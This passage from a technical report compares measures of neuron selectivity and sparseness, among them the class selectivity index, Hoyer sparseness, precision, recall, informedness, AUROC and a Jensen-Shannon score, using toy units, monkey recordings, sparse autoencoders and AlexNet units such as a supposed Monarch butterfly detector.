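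The index can also miss the problem it was designed to detect. The same few principal components dominate the response to every image, but their responses can be positive or negative, so the correlation between responses to different images is about 0 on average. Correlating the magnitudes of the responses would show that the same components dominate each time.

### Direct recordings from a thousand neurons

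Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, recorded 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. They recorded many neighbouring cells at once by using a microscope to track a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cells fire. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's maximum. On average, an image strongly activated 0.49% of the neurons in the first monkey and 0.42% in the second, and a neuron responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images.

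These two percentages have to match because they use the same threshold for each neuron, so both measure the density of a single on/off table. The match is therefore not evidence that the two kinds of sparseness go together, although Tang and colleagues present it that way. In the first monkey, 6.0 neurons per image times 2,250 images makes 13,500 strong responses, and 11 images per neuron times 1,225 neurons makes 13,475. The small difference is due to rounding.

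The density is a real finding, and so is how accurately a simple classifier identified the image from the neurons' responses. It was right 54% of the time in one monkey and 38% in the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it still reached 28% and 21%. This accuracy would be impossible if the same neurons responded in the same way to every image.

These results are compatible with the high pseudosparseness in other recordings. Tang and colleagues measured each cell's change in fluorescence relative to its own baseline, which removes most of the baseline differences that raise the index. They also located cells by their responses to the images, so their sample excluded cells that never responded. Including those cells would have made the population look even sparser.

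Unresponsive cells can account for much of a population's sparseness. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008), half of the neurons in the rat auditory cortex did not respond significantly to any of the tones, and many of the responses that did occur were brief or weak. Only a small fraction of the population responded vigorously to any given tone. Narrow tuning was not the reason, since the neurons that responded were often broadly tuned.

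### Sparseness of a single hidden vector

Papers on language models often calculate only population sparseness. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026), which studies how certain prompts change a model's internal states, computes the Hoyer sparseness of each token's hidden vector (the list of values in one layer), then averages over tokens and groups of layers. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one vector per input, taken from the last layer at the final token. It reports Hoyer sparseness and top-k energy, which is the share of the vector's sum of squares that comes from the largest k percent of its values.

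Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs produce sparser vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparseness rose steadily over five difficulty levels of mathematics problems. It also rose when they added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, lengthened the text or supplied a context that contradicted what the model had learned. The effect is noisy for individual inputs but consistent over data sets.

This is good evidence that fewer coordinates hold most of the activity when the input is hard. Jin and colleagues also say the model uses a more concentrated set of features, but that claim requires evidence about the rows. As with kurtosis, one large constant coordinate can produce a high score. If one of 1,000 coordinates is always 60 and the others have a magnitude of 1, Hoyer sparseness is 0.52. If the others shrink to 0.5 on hard inputs, the score rises to 0.74, although no coordinate has become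 more selective. Researchers therefore need to check whether the same coordinates dominate on easy and hard inputs.

Counting active units has the same limitation. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty on activity. Over about a million tokens, the model averaged fewer than 30 non-zero activations per token per layer, though a layer's highest count was often more than ten times its mean. Such counts show how much computation a program can skip for each token, but they show little about individual units. In a layer of 6,000 units, 30 active units per token would mean that the average unit is active on 0.5% of tokens, but the same average could come from 30 units that are always active and 5,970 that never are.

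### Dead and always-active units

Some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of units active for each token, which largely determines their population sparseness, but individual units can still be active very often or never. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which includes autoencoders of this kind, calls units "dense" if they are active on more than 10% of tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that units that never activate tend to stay inactive because the weights that determine when they respond receive no gradient during training.

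Dead units add zeros to every column. If 100 units all give the same response to every input, the Hoyer and Gini sparseness for each input is 0. Adding 900 dead units raises these scores to 0.71 and 0.90. Average lifetime sparseness stays at 0 if the researcher skips the dead units, but rises to 0.90 if each counts as 1. Average population sparseness and average lifetime sparseness can therefore both be high even when no unit distinguishes between inputs.

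An always-active unit barely affects average lifetime sparseness, because it is one unit among many. Its effect on population sparseness depends on its strength. It makes each column slightly denser if it responds about as strongly as other active units, but it makes every column look sparse if it is much stronger, like the coordinate fixed at 60.

Measuring both lifetime and population sparseness can expose some of these cases. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* measured both in deep networks, using 2,000 photographs, and recorded how often each unit was silent. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) increased the number of model neurons from 2 to 2,048 and reports that sparseness rose by two measures, the share of neurons above a threshold and the lifetime Vinje-Gallant score.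 (The printed formula for the first measure gives the share of active neurons, which should fall as a code becomes sparser.) The lifetime score is a useful check because if the extra neurons had only fired at a constant low rate, a smaller share of neurons would have passed the threshold, but average lifetime sparseness would have fallen.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reports enough measures to separate live units from dead ones. The networks, each with 1,000 hidden units, memorize their training examples and only later learn the general rule. In the parity task, the input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. In the XOR task, the network sorts points from four noisy clusters into two classes.

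The last two columns of this table are calculated from Leon's averages for three versions of the network.

| Network | Dead units | Average share of inputs for which a unit is inactive | Hoyer per unit | Share of inputs that activate the average live unit | Hoyer per live unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, without inhibition and decorrelation | 83.3% | 86.3% | 0.855 | 82% | 0.13 |
| Parity, without gain and threshold modulation | 55.9% | 86.2% | 0.821 | 31% | 0.59 |
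| XOR, without threshold modulation | 0% | 83.6% | 0.747 | 16% | 0.75 |

In the first network, 16.7% of the units are live, and 13.7% of the cells in the activation table are active. The average live unit therefore responds to 0.137/0.167, or 82%, of the inputs. This network has the sparsest units of the three by Leon's averages, but counting only live units reverses the order and makes its units the densest.

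The Hoyer average must include the dead units with a score of 1 or close to it, because the live units alone could contribute at most 0.167. Leon states this scoring rule only for inputs that activate no units. Dead units lower other averages, such as that of purity, the share of a unit's activity that belongs to its preferred class. With two classes, no live unit can have a purity below 0.5, but the first network's average is 0.096. Leon interprets this network's many dead units as a sign that it has compressed its computation, which fits the finding that about seven units are enough to reproduce its decisions.

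The first network also has an average Hoyer sparseness per input of 0.999, yet different inputs activate mostly the same units. In Leon's overlap scores, the units active for both of two inputs make up on average 93% of those active for either when the inputs come from different classes, and 94% when they come from the same class. These percentages include very weak responses, so the strongest unit may still change from one input to the next.

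## Precision, recall and other detection measures

Sparseness scores ignore which images produce a unit's strong responses. Detection measures start from that question. They treat the unit as a detector for one class, with a threshold. A response above the threshold counts as a detection and a response below it does not, so the unit can miss images that belong to the class or respond to images that don't. Four quantities describe these errors:

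- recall: the share of the class's members above the threshold
- false-positive rate: the share of non-members above the threshold
- precision: the share of images above the threshold that are members
- false-discovery share: the share of images above the threshold that are non-members, or 1 minus precision

For example, if a unit's activation exceeds the threshold for 80 of the 100 images in class A and 90 of the 900 other images, its recall is 0.8, its false-positive rate is 0.1 and its precision is 80/170, or about 0.47.

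All four depend only on the order of the responses. Adding a constant to every response, or multiplying every response by a positive constant, only moves the threshold. The raised-baseline unit therefore scores the same as the whole-class unit on every measure built from these quantities, although its class selectivity index was 0.05 and its Gini sparseness 0.01.

### Precision among the most activating images

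In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and showed the relevant region of each to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker named the images' common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to objects and whole scenes. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. For example, if the theme was lamps and 50 of the 60 images fitted it, the unit's precision would be 0.83.

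The researchers analysed only the units that scored above 0.75, about 60% of each layer. They used this cut-off for every kind of theme, so an object detector was a unit that scored above 0.75 and had an object as its theme. The later layers of the scene network had more object detectors than the same layers of the object network, even though the scene network's training labels named no objects.

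Gale and colleagues replaced the workers with class labels and calculated the largest share of the same 60 images that came from any one class. If the two-class unit responds to school buses and trolleybuses, a worker will probably write "bus" and accept all 60 images, which gives a precision of 1, but the labels give about 0.5. Workers also choose the theme after seeing the images that determine the score, which makes a high score easier to get.

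The result also depends on the number of images, k. The table shows the average share of class A among each test unit's top k images, with ties broken at random.

| Unit | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 60 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raised-baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partial-class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two-class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
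| One-image | 1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With k = 60, the partial-class unit scores as high as the whole-class unit, because its 60 full responses exactly fill the sample. With k = 100, the 40 images it misses lower its score. With k = 200, even a perfect detector cannot score above 0.5, since the class has only 100 members.

Top-k precision gives no information about images below the top k. With k = 60, a unit whose activation was 1 for 60 butterfly images and 0.99 for every other image would have a precision of 1. ImageNet's training set has about 1,300 images per class, so 60 images are less than 5% of a class, and a unit could miss 95% of its class and still have a precision of 1. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so no unit can score above 50/60, or about 0.83, for a single class.

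Researchers still use the method, often with language models in place of the workers. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) had a language model caption each neuron's top 20 images. Two models then judged whether a proposed explanation fitted each caption. On average, one model judged that it fitted 83% of the images, and the other 82%. But these averages cover only the 430 neurons whose top images looked most alike, up to 20 per layer, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron. They also don't measure how many matching images failed to activate the neurons.

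### Counting the classes among the top images

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, asked how many classes the top images come from. They weighted each of a neuron's top N images by its activation relative to the neuron's maximum, then found M, the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight. Their index is

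(N − M) / (N − 1).

It is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if every image comes from a different class. They call it the class selectivity index, but it is a different measure from the index of the same name by Morcos and colleagues.

Rafegas and colleagues reported results with N = 100 and required the classes to cover all of the weight. Under that rule the weights don't affect the score, because a class counts in full if it has even one active image among the 100. In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier, more than half of the neurons scored above 0.6, and about 20% had fewer than 20 classes among their top images. Rafegas and colleagues consider fewer than 40 classes very selective for a dataset with 1,000. That is reasonable relative to chance, because 100 random images would come from about 95 classes and score 0.05. But a neuron that responded equally to ten unrelated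 classes would still score 0.91.

With only ten classes in the dataset, 0.91 is also the lowest possible score. The partial-class unit gets this score because the 40 weaker responses in its top 100 will usually include all nine other classes. If the classes had to cover only 70% of the weight, class A alone would be enough and the unit's score would be 1. The two-class unit scores 0.99. The one-image unit scores 1, since its other 99 images have no weight.

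### Recall and informedness

The strictest test of a detector is the localist criterion, which requires a unit to respond more to every member of a class than to any non-member. Bowers and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, in their work on models of short-term memory. According to Gale and colleagues, units that met the criterion appeared when a network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argue that overlapping patterns for several words would blend ambiguously, and that separate units avoid this problem. However, the networks were very small, so size could also explain why researchers don't find localist units in large image classifiers.

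A yes-or-no criterion is of little use when almost every unit fails it, so Gale and colleagues also used two graded versions. For recall at perfect precision, they took the class of the image that activates the unit most and calculated the fraction of that class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class. A score of 1 means the unit is localist. Recall at 95% precision allows 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

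The allowance can change a unit's score a lot. If the whole-class unit responded with 2 to one image outside class A, its recall for class A at perfect precision would fall from 1 to 0. Its recall at 95% precision would still be 1, because a threshold that includes that image and all 100 class members has a precision of 100/101.

Perfect precision also becomes harder as the test grows. Suppose each non-member has a 1 in 100,000 chance of activating a unit more than every member does. With 900 non-members, the unit fails the localist criterion less than 1% of the time. With 720,000, roughly the number in Gale and colleagues' test of AlexNet, it fails 99.9% of the time.

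Informedness combines recall with the false-positive rate:

informedness = recall − false-positive rate.

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that responds equally often to members and non-members of a class. Maximum informedness is its highest value over all classes and thresholds.

| Unit | Top-60 precision | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
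| Whole-class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raised-baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial-class | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two-class | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| One-image | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The one-image unit ranks first or joint first on the class selectivity index, kurtosis and all the scores from the activity fraction to Gini, but last on top-60 precision and maximum informedness. It ranks last on top-60 precision only because it has fewer than 60 active images. Its recall at perfect precision is 0.01, just above that of the two-class unit.

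Recall at perfect precision ranks the partial-class unit above the two-class unit, and informedness reverses the order. The two-class unit has zero recall at perfect precision because it responds as strongly to class B as to class A. But it detects all of class A and responds to only 100 of the 900 other images, so its informedness is 1 − 0.11, or 0.89. The partial-class unit never responds fully to the wrong class but misses 40 images. Which unit is the better detector depends on whether a missed image is worse than a false detection, and informedness gives the two error rates equal weight.

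Choosing the best class and threshold inflates maximum informedness, just as choosing the best class inflates the class selectivity index, but the effect is much smaller for on/off units. The random unit that responds to 1% of images, tested on 1,000 classes of 50 images, typically had a class selectivity index of 0.78. Its maximum informedness is only about 0.07, because four hits in 50 images is a recall of 0.08. For a unit with random graded responses, the free choice of threshold raises maximum informedness to roughly 0.26 with 50 images per class and 0.05 with 1,300.

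### Why rare classes lower precision

Prevalence is the share of all inputs that belong to the class. Suppose a class makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, and a unit detects every member with a false-positive rate of only 1%. Among 100,000 inputs, it detects all 100 members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Its precision is 100/1,099, or 0.09, while its informedness is 0.99. In general,

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate),

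where p is the prevalence. To reach a precision of 0.5 for this class with full recall, the unit needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and to reach 0.9 it needs about 0.01%.

The term "false alarm rate" can refer to either the false-positive rate (0.01 here) or the false-discovery share (0.91). Gale and colleagues define it as the false-positive rate, but the values above 99% they report for AlexNet units can only be false-discovery shares. A unit with a false-positive rate of 99% could not have an informedness above 0.01.

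Recall, the false-positive rate and informedness don't depend on prevalence, because each rate is calculated from only members or only non-members. Precision, top-k precision and recall at 95% precision do depend on it. If a researcher showed the two-class unit ten copies of each class A image, its precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.91, but its informedness would stay at 0.89.

Informedness doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on the choice of stimuli. Adding 90 classes to which the two-class unit doesn't respond lowers its false-positive rate from 11% to 1% and raises its informedness to 0.99. With 1,000 classes, its informedness would be 0.999. Precision is steadier here, because half of the unit's detections of class A are wrong in every case. With informedness, as with the class selectivity index, a large number of easy non-members can hide a few classes that the unit completely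 confuses with the target class.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is even less useful. If a class makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, a unit that never responds has an accuracy of 99.9% for that class.

### Scores without a threshold

A single threshold discards much of the response distribution, so two common scores combine all possible thresholds. The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random member activates the unit more than a random non-member, with ties counting as half, and its chance level is 0.5. Britten and colleagues made the same comparison with an imaginary observer who had to use a neuron's spikes to tell two directions of motion apart. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its chance level is the prevalence.

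A third score, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory. It is the difference between the mean responses to members and non-members, divided by their typical standard deviation. For that standard deviation, the table uses the square root of the average of the two variances.

| Unit | AUROC | AUPRC | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-class | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Raised-baseline | 1 | 1 | infinite |
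| Partial-class | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| Two-class | 0.94 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| One-image | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The two-class unit has the higher AUROC and the partial-class unit has the higher AUPRC, so the two measures disagree even though neither requires choosing a threshold. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on prevalence. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports AUPRC for this reason, because detecting one class among as many as 1,000 is a highly imbalanced task.

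*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used AUROC to assign each neuron of a protein language model to the concept it detects best. For neurons that respond with mostly negative values, the researchers used 1 minus the AUROC, so a neuron that marks a concept by a strong decrease could still score highly. They also recorded each neuron's best AUROC on randomly sampled tokens, which shows how high the best of many concepts can score by chance. For two kinds of concept, they required an AUROC of at least 0.99. This threshold is strict for a common concept, but the detector in the last section would pass with an AUROC of 0.995, even though its precision is 0.09.

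Researchers adopted d-prime for network units from work on recordings in monkeys. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) followed an earlier study of the macaque brain in using it to compare responses to faces with responses to other objects. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) calculated it for scenes, tools and faces. The second study's formula takes the absolute difference between the mean responses, so a unit that responds less to faces than to everything else can score as highly as one that responds more.

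Like kurtosis, d-prime ignores any constant baseline, but it is sensitive to noise. If every response varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the whole-class unit would have a d-prime of 20. The raised-baseline unit would have a d-prime of only 2, because its two groups of responses are 0.1 apart. This difference is reasonable, because the next layer can't easily separate responses that overlap due to noise.

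A given d-prime has a fixed meaning only if both sets of responses are Gaussian with equal spread. The 2023 study assumes similar spreads, but a unit that stays at zero for most images will often violate that assumption. With Gaussian responses of equal spread, a d-prime of 1.1 would limit the partial-class unit's informedness to about 0.43, yet the unit reaches 0.6 with no false detections. The value of d-prime also depends on the denominator. The two-class unit scores 4.0 in the table, 5.7 if the denominator is the average of the two standard deviations, and 3.0 if it weights the variances by the number of images.

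Cohen's d is a similar measure that usually has the weighted denominator. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used it to find language-model neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. It classed a neuron as sense-selective if its d was above 2, and as sense-blind if its d was below 0.5 and it was active enough. With Gaussian responses and two equally common senses, a neuron with a d of 2 would identify the right sense 84% of the time. At the same threshold, the neuron would have a precision of only about 0.005 when used to detect a class with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

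### The Jensen-Shannon score

The measures so far compare one class with all the others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare a unit's responses to many concepts at once. They studied language-model neurons and the units of sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into sparse parts. Researchers hope that each autoencoder unit, often called a feature or latent, will be monosemantic, or represent a single concept.

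Counting how many neurons respond to several concepts was too crude for this purpose. A neuron might respond to both sports news and business news, but so much more strongly to sports that its response still reveals the topic. The researchers therefore estimated the distribution of each neuron's responses separately for each of k concepts and mixed the k distributions in equal parts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy (uncertainty) of this mixture minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. The score is

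√(divergence / log<sub>2</sub> k).

A neuron's score is 0 if it responds the same way to every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A layer's score is the average over its neurons.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the layer score for four categories of news rose from 0.37 for the original neurons to 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the scores were 0.41, 0.62 and 0.68. The gain was smallest for emotions, from 0.32 to 0.45 with the larger autoencoder. At a given size, the autoencoder with fewer active features per input scored higher. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters also scored higher with an autoencoder on all five datasets.

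When all concepts have equal weight, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between the concept and the response. The score then measures how well the concept can be predicted from the response, which is not what "monosemantic" usually means. The staircase unit, which responds with a different value to each of ten classes, gets a perfect 1 even though it responds to all of them. The formula gives 0.47 for the two-class unit, 0.38 for the whole-class and raised-baseline units, 0.28 for the partial-class unit and 0.03 for the one-image unit. A perfect detector of one concept would score 0.64 among four concepts and 0.31 among 14.

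Fereidouni and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assigning a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all come from a single concept. This rule raises the whole-class unit's score from 0.38 to 1, but also the one-image unit's from 0.03 to 1. The raised-baseline unit stays at 0.38 because it is active for every class. The original neurons are also active on every input, so the rule can raise only the autoencoders' scores and may account for some of the reported gap.

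Experiments on removing concepts provide more independent evidence. The researchers weakened a layer's activations to erase one concept, then compared the loss of accuracy on that concept with the average loss on the others. Across models and datasets, higher Jensen-Shannon scores went with more selective erasure, with a correlation of 0.77 for methods that weaken activations partially and 0.66 for setting whole neurons to zero. Some of the partial methods use the same response distributions as the score, so a correlation is less surprising for them. That does not explain the correlation for zeroing whole neurons, but a general difference between autoencoders and original neurons could produce much of both correlations.

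The score also requires a label for every input. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) point out this limitation in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* and note that there is no consensus on how to measure monosemanticity. Their alternative takes pairs of images that activate a feature and divides the number of other active features the two images share by the number of all features active for either. A feature that responds to similar images should score highly. But like top-k precision, this method uses only images that activate the feature, so a feature that responds to half of all butterfly images can score as well as one that responds to all of them.

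### Testing the measures on neuron explanations

Researchers now often write a short description of what a unit responds to, such as "dogs", and then score how well the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the definitions above. The results below use this report's definitions.

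One test of detection measures changed the labels of a concept that matched a unit. Removing half of the labels at random made the concept too narrow, as if "dogs" had become "some dogs". Adding random images until the concept had twice as many members made it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

Precision never fell when the concept became too broad. A unit that responds only to dogs also has perfect precision for "animals", because every dog is an animal. Recall fell for only 46% of units when the concept became too narrow, since a unit that responds to all dogs also responds to any subset of dogs. AUROC failed one of these two tests whichever way round the researchers calculated it.

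Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose the whole-class unit responds to a class with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and half of the class loses its labels. Precision and AUROC both start at 1. Precision drops to 0.5, but AUROC drops only to 0.99975, because the unlabelled members are a tiny share of all non-members. With a prevalence of 1 in 10, AUROC would fall to 0.97, a more noticeable drop.

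Five scores passed both tests: the F1 score, intersection over union, AUPRC, cosine similarity and the ordinary correlation between the unit's responses and the labels. AUPRC was borderline when calculated in the opposite direction. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and is high only if both are high. Intersection over union is the number of images that are both members and above the threshold divided by the number that are either. The researchers also tested how well each score picked the correct description for units with a known function, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.67 for precision alone.

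Correlation passed only when the sample represented the full range of inputs. It failed when half the sample came from the inputs that activated the unit most, a common shortcut in work on language models. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that such a sample makes correlation behave more like precision.

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the right answers are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 artificial features and scored each autoencoder unit as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best autoencoders reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more units to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision. Supervised classifiers reached an F1 of 0.974. Their AUROC was 0.9999 and their accuracy 0.9998, although on average they missed about 3% of a feature's occurrences and 2% of their detections were wrong.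 When AUROC and accuracy are this close to 1, they leave little room to compare detectors of rare features.

For real language models, recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of texts that express a given concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) approximated recall by showing a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts activated the feature. The paper tested 2,061 of an autoencoder's million features. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

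Flaws in the new texts don't explain most of these failures. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and 83% of those that did activate it. Average recall was also lower in larger autoencoders. Tian and colleagues probably understate the problem, because they had to exclude features that were rare or needed a long context, and because most of the 15 examples were among the feature's strongest. A feature that responds reliably to such texts may still miss weaker expressions of the same concept.

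High precision and recall can also result from chance or from a correlated property. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) matched autoencoder features to attributes people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly, and scored the matches by F1. Even untrained autoencoders scored higher when they had more features, because some features matched an attribute by accident. The researchers therefore subtracted the untrained autoencoders' scores from those of the trained ones.

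They then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. In one common type of autoencoder, trained on bird photographs, F1 kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked with far fewer features and then deteriorated sharply. In the larger autoencoders, many features that detected an attribute well in ordinary photographs were probably responding to something else that usually appears with it.

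## AlexNet units scored by several measures

Zhou and colleagues used precision to find object detectors, while Morcos and colleagues used the class selectivity index and found that selective units were not especially important. It was unclear whether these findings conflicted, because the two measures might pick out different units.

In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), Gale, Blything and colleagues therefore scored the same AlexNet units by both measures and by recall at perfect precision, which they called top-class selectivity. In 2020, Gale and colleagues added recall at 95% precision, maximum informedness and some units from two newer networks. The AlexNet scores come from the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, about 720 per class.

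The sampled units come from three hidden layers of AlexNet: conv5, the last convolutional layer, and fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A unit's name gives its layer and number, so fc6.1199 is unit 1199 of layer fc6.

### High indices, low recall

| Layer | Units scored | Mean precision in the top 100 | Mean index | Mean index for the second-best class |
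|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 233 of 256 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | 2,738 of 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | 2,239 of 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In fc7, 1,487 units (two thirds of those scored) had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The precision scores are still well above chance, because 100 random images would usually include only two from their most common class.

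None of the hidden units was localist. Mean recall at perfect precision was below 0.0025 in all three layers, which is fewer than two images for a class of average size. The lowest score is one image, because the measure uses the class of the unit's most activating image. So for a typical unit, the second or third most activating image comes from a different class.

Unit fc7.255 had the highest recall at perfect precision, 0.08. The unit has an index of 0.90, and 97 of its top 100 images show Monarch butterflies. But the 721,536 photographs include 1,241 of Monarchs, and at least one photograph of something else activated the unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

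### The supposed butterfly detector

Unit fc6.1199 also responds most strongly to Monarchs, which make up 59 of the 60 images that activate it most. That is a precision of 0.98, above the cut-off of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues set for an object detector. The unit's index is 0.92.

Those 59 images are less than 5% of the Monarchs. Another 72 Monarchs produce no response, and zero is the unit's most common response to the class. The rest are spread over the whole range up to the maximum of 95, and the class mean is 39.2. Poor photographs don't seem to explain this spread, since the examples that Gale and colleagues print from the bottom, middle and top of the range are all recognizable as Monarchs.

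An index of 0.92 means that the unit's mean response to Monarchs is 24 times its mean response to all other images, so the second mean must be about 1.6. That mean is low, and the index therefore high, because the unit gives no response to 596,734 images, or 83% of the total. The non-Monarch images that do activate it produce an average response of nine or ten.

Gale and colleagues conclude that calling this unit a Monarch detector is misleading, and suggest that it responds to unknown features that are weakly correlated with the category. The first point is fair, because the top 60 images don't show that the unit misses some butterflies. But "weakly" understates the correlation, since the unit responds to 94% of Monarchs and 17% of other images, and its informedness is 0.82 at its best threshold.

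### A high index with low precision

Unit fc7.31 has the highest index of any hidden unit scored, 0.94, but only 11 of its top 100 images come from the class it is supposedly selective for. The gap is wider for unit fc6.582, which has an index of 0.93 and a precision of 0.01.

This can happen with a hypothetical unit that responds with 32 to every image of one class, with 50 to a random 2% of all other images, and with 0 to the rest. Its mean response is 32 for the class and 1 for the other images, so the index is 0.94. But 2% of 720,000 is about 14,400 images, and all of them activate the unit more than any image in the class does, so its precision in the top 100 is 0. Choosing the best of 1,000 classes also tends to inflate the index of units that respond rarely.

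The 2019 paper also compares the index for each unit's best and second-best classes, and the two values are nearly equal in every layer. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. But the most common class among its top 100 images is orangutans, with 14.

This is good evidence that the index does not identify units devoted to one class, but the units may still have preferences. The two highest of 1,000 class means will usually be close together. ImageNet also has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a unit that responds to dogs in general would have nearly equal scores for its two best classes. The results for maypoles, chainsaws and orangutans are harder to explain this way.

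The correlations between the measures were mostly weak:

| | Index | Recall at 95% precision | Maximum informedness | Number of classes in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.68 |
| Index | | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.47 |
| Recall at 95% precision | | | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Maximum informedness | | | | −0.22 |

With a correlation of 0.38, the index accounts for only 14% of the variation in precision. Part of that 14% may come from differences between layers, because both measures rise from conv5 to fc7. The strongest correlation, −0.68, follows partly from how the measures are defined, since a top 100 dominated by one class leaves few places for other classes. All the correlations are statistically significant, but with over 5,000 units, even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant.

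### "Over 99% false alarms"

Unit 3290, which also prefers Monarchs, has the highest maximum informedness, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report a false alarm rate above 99% for this unit at its best threshold, and at least 96% for every unit. The reported rate is a false-discovery share, not the false-positive rate defined in their methods section, which cannot exceed 9% when informedness is 0.91.

The figure is slightly too high even as a false-discovery share. If the unit detects all 1,241 Monarchs and has a false-positive rate of 9%, about 64,800 other images are above the threshold, and they make up 98.1% of the detections. Lower recall with the same informedness gives a smaller share, so 98.1% is the maximum. The paper also reports over 99% for fc6.1199, where the maximum is about 98.7%. The calculation may have included every image with a response above zero, which would give 99.1% for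 fc6.1199.

This share is so large mostly because only 1 in 581 images is a Monarch. The next table keeps the recall at 1 and the false-positive rate at 9%, and changes only how common Monarchs are.

| Share of Monarchs among the images | False-discovery share of this unit | False-discovery share of a unit that responds at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% |
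| 1 in 581 | 98.1% | 99.8% |

An image that activates the study's best unit above its threshold is 11 times as likely to be a Monarch as an image chosen at random, yet in the last row this unit scores almost as badly as one that has learned nothing.

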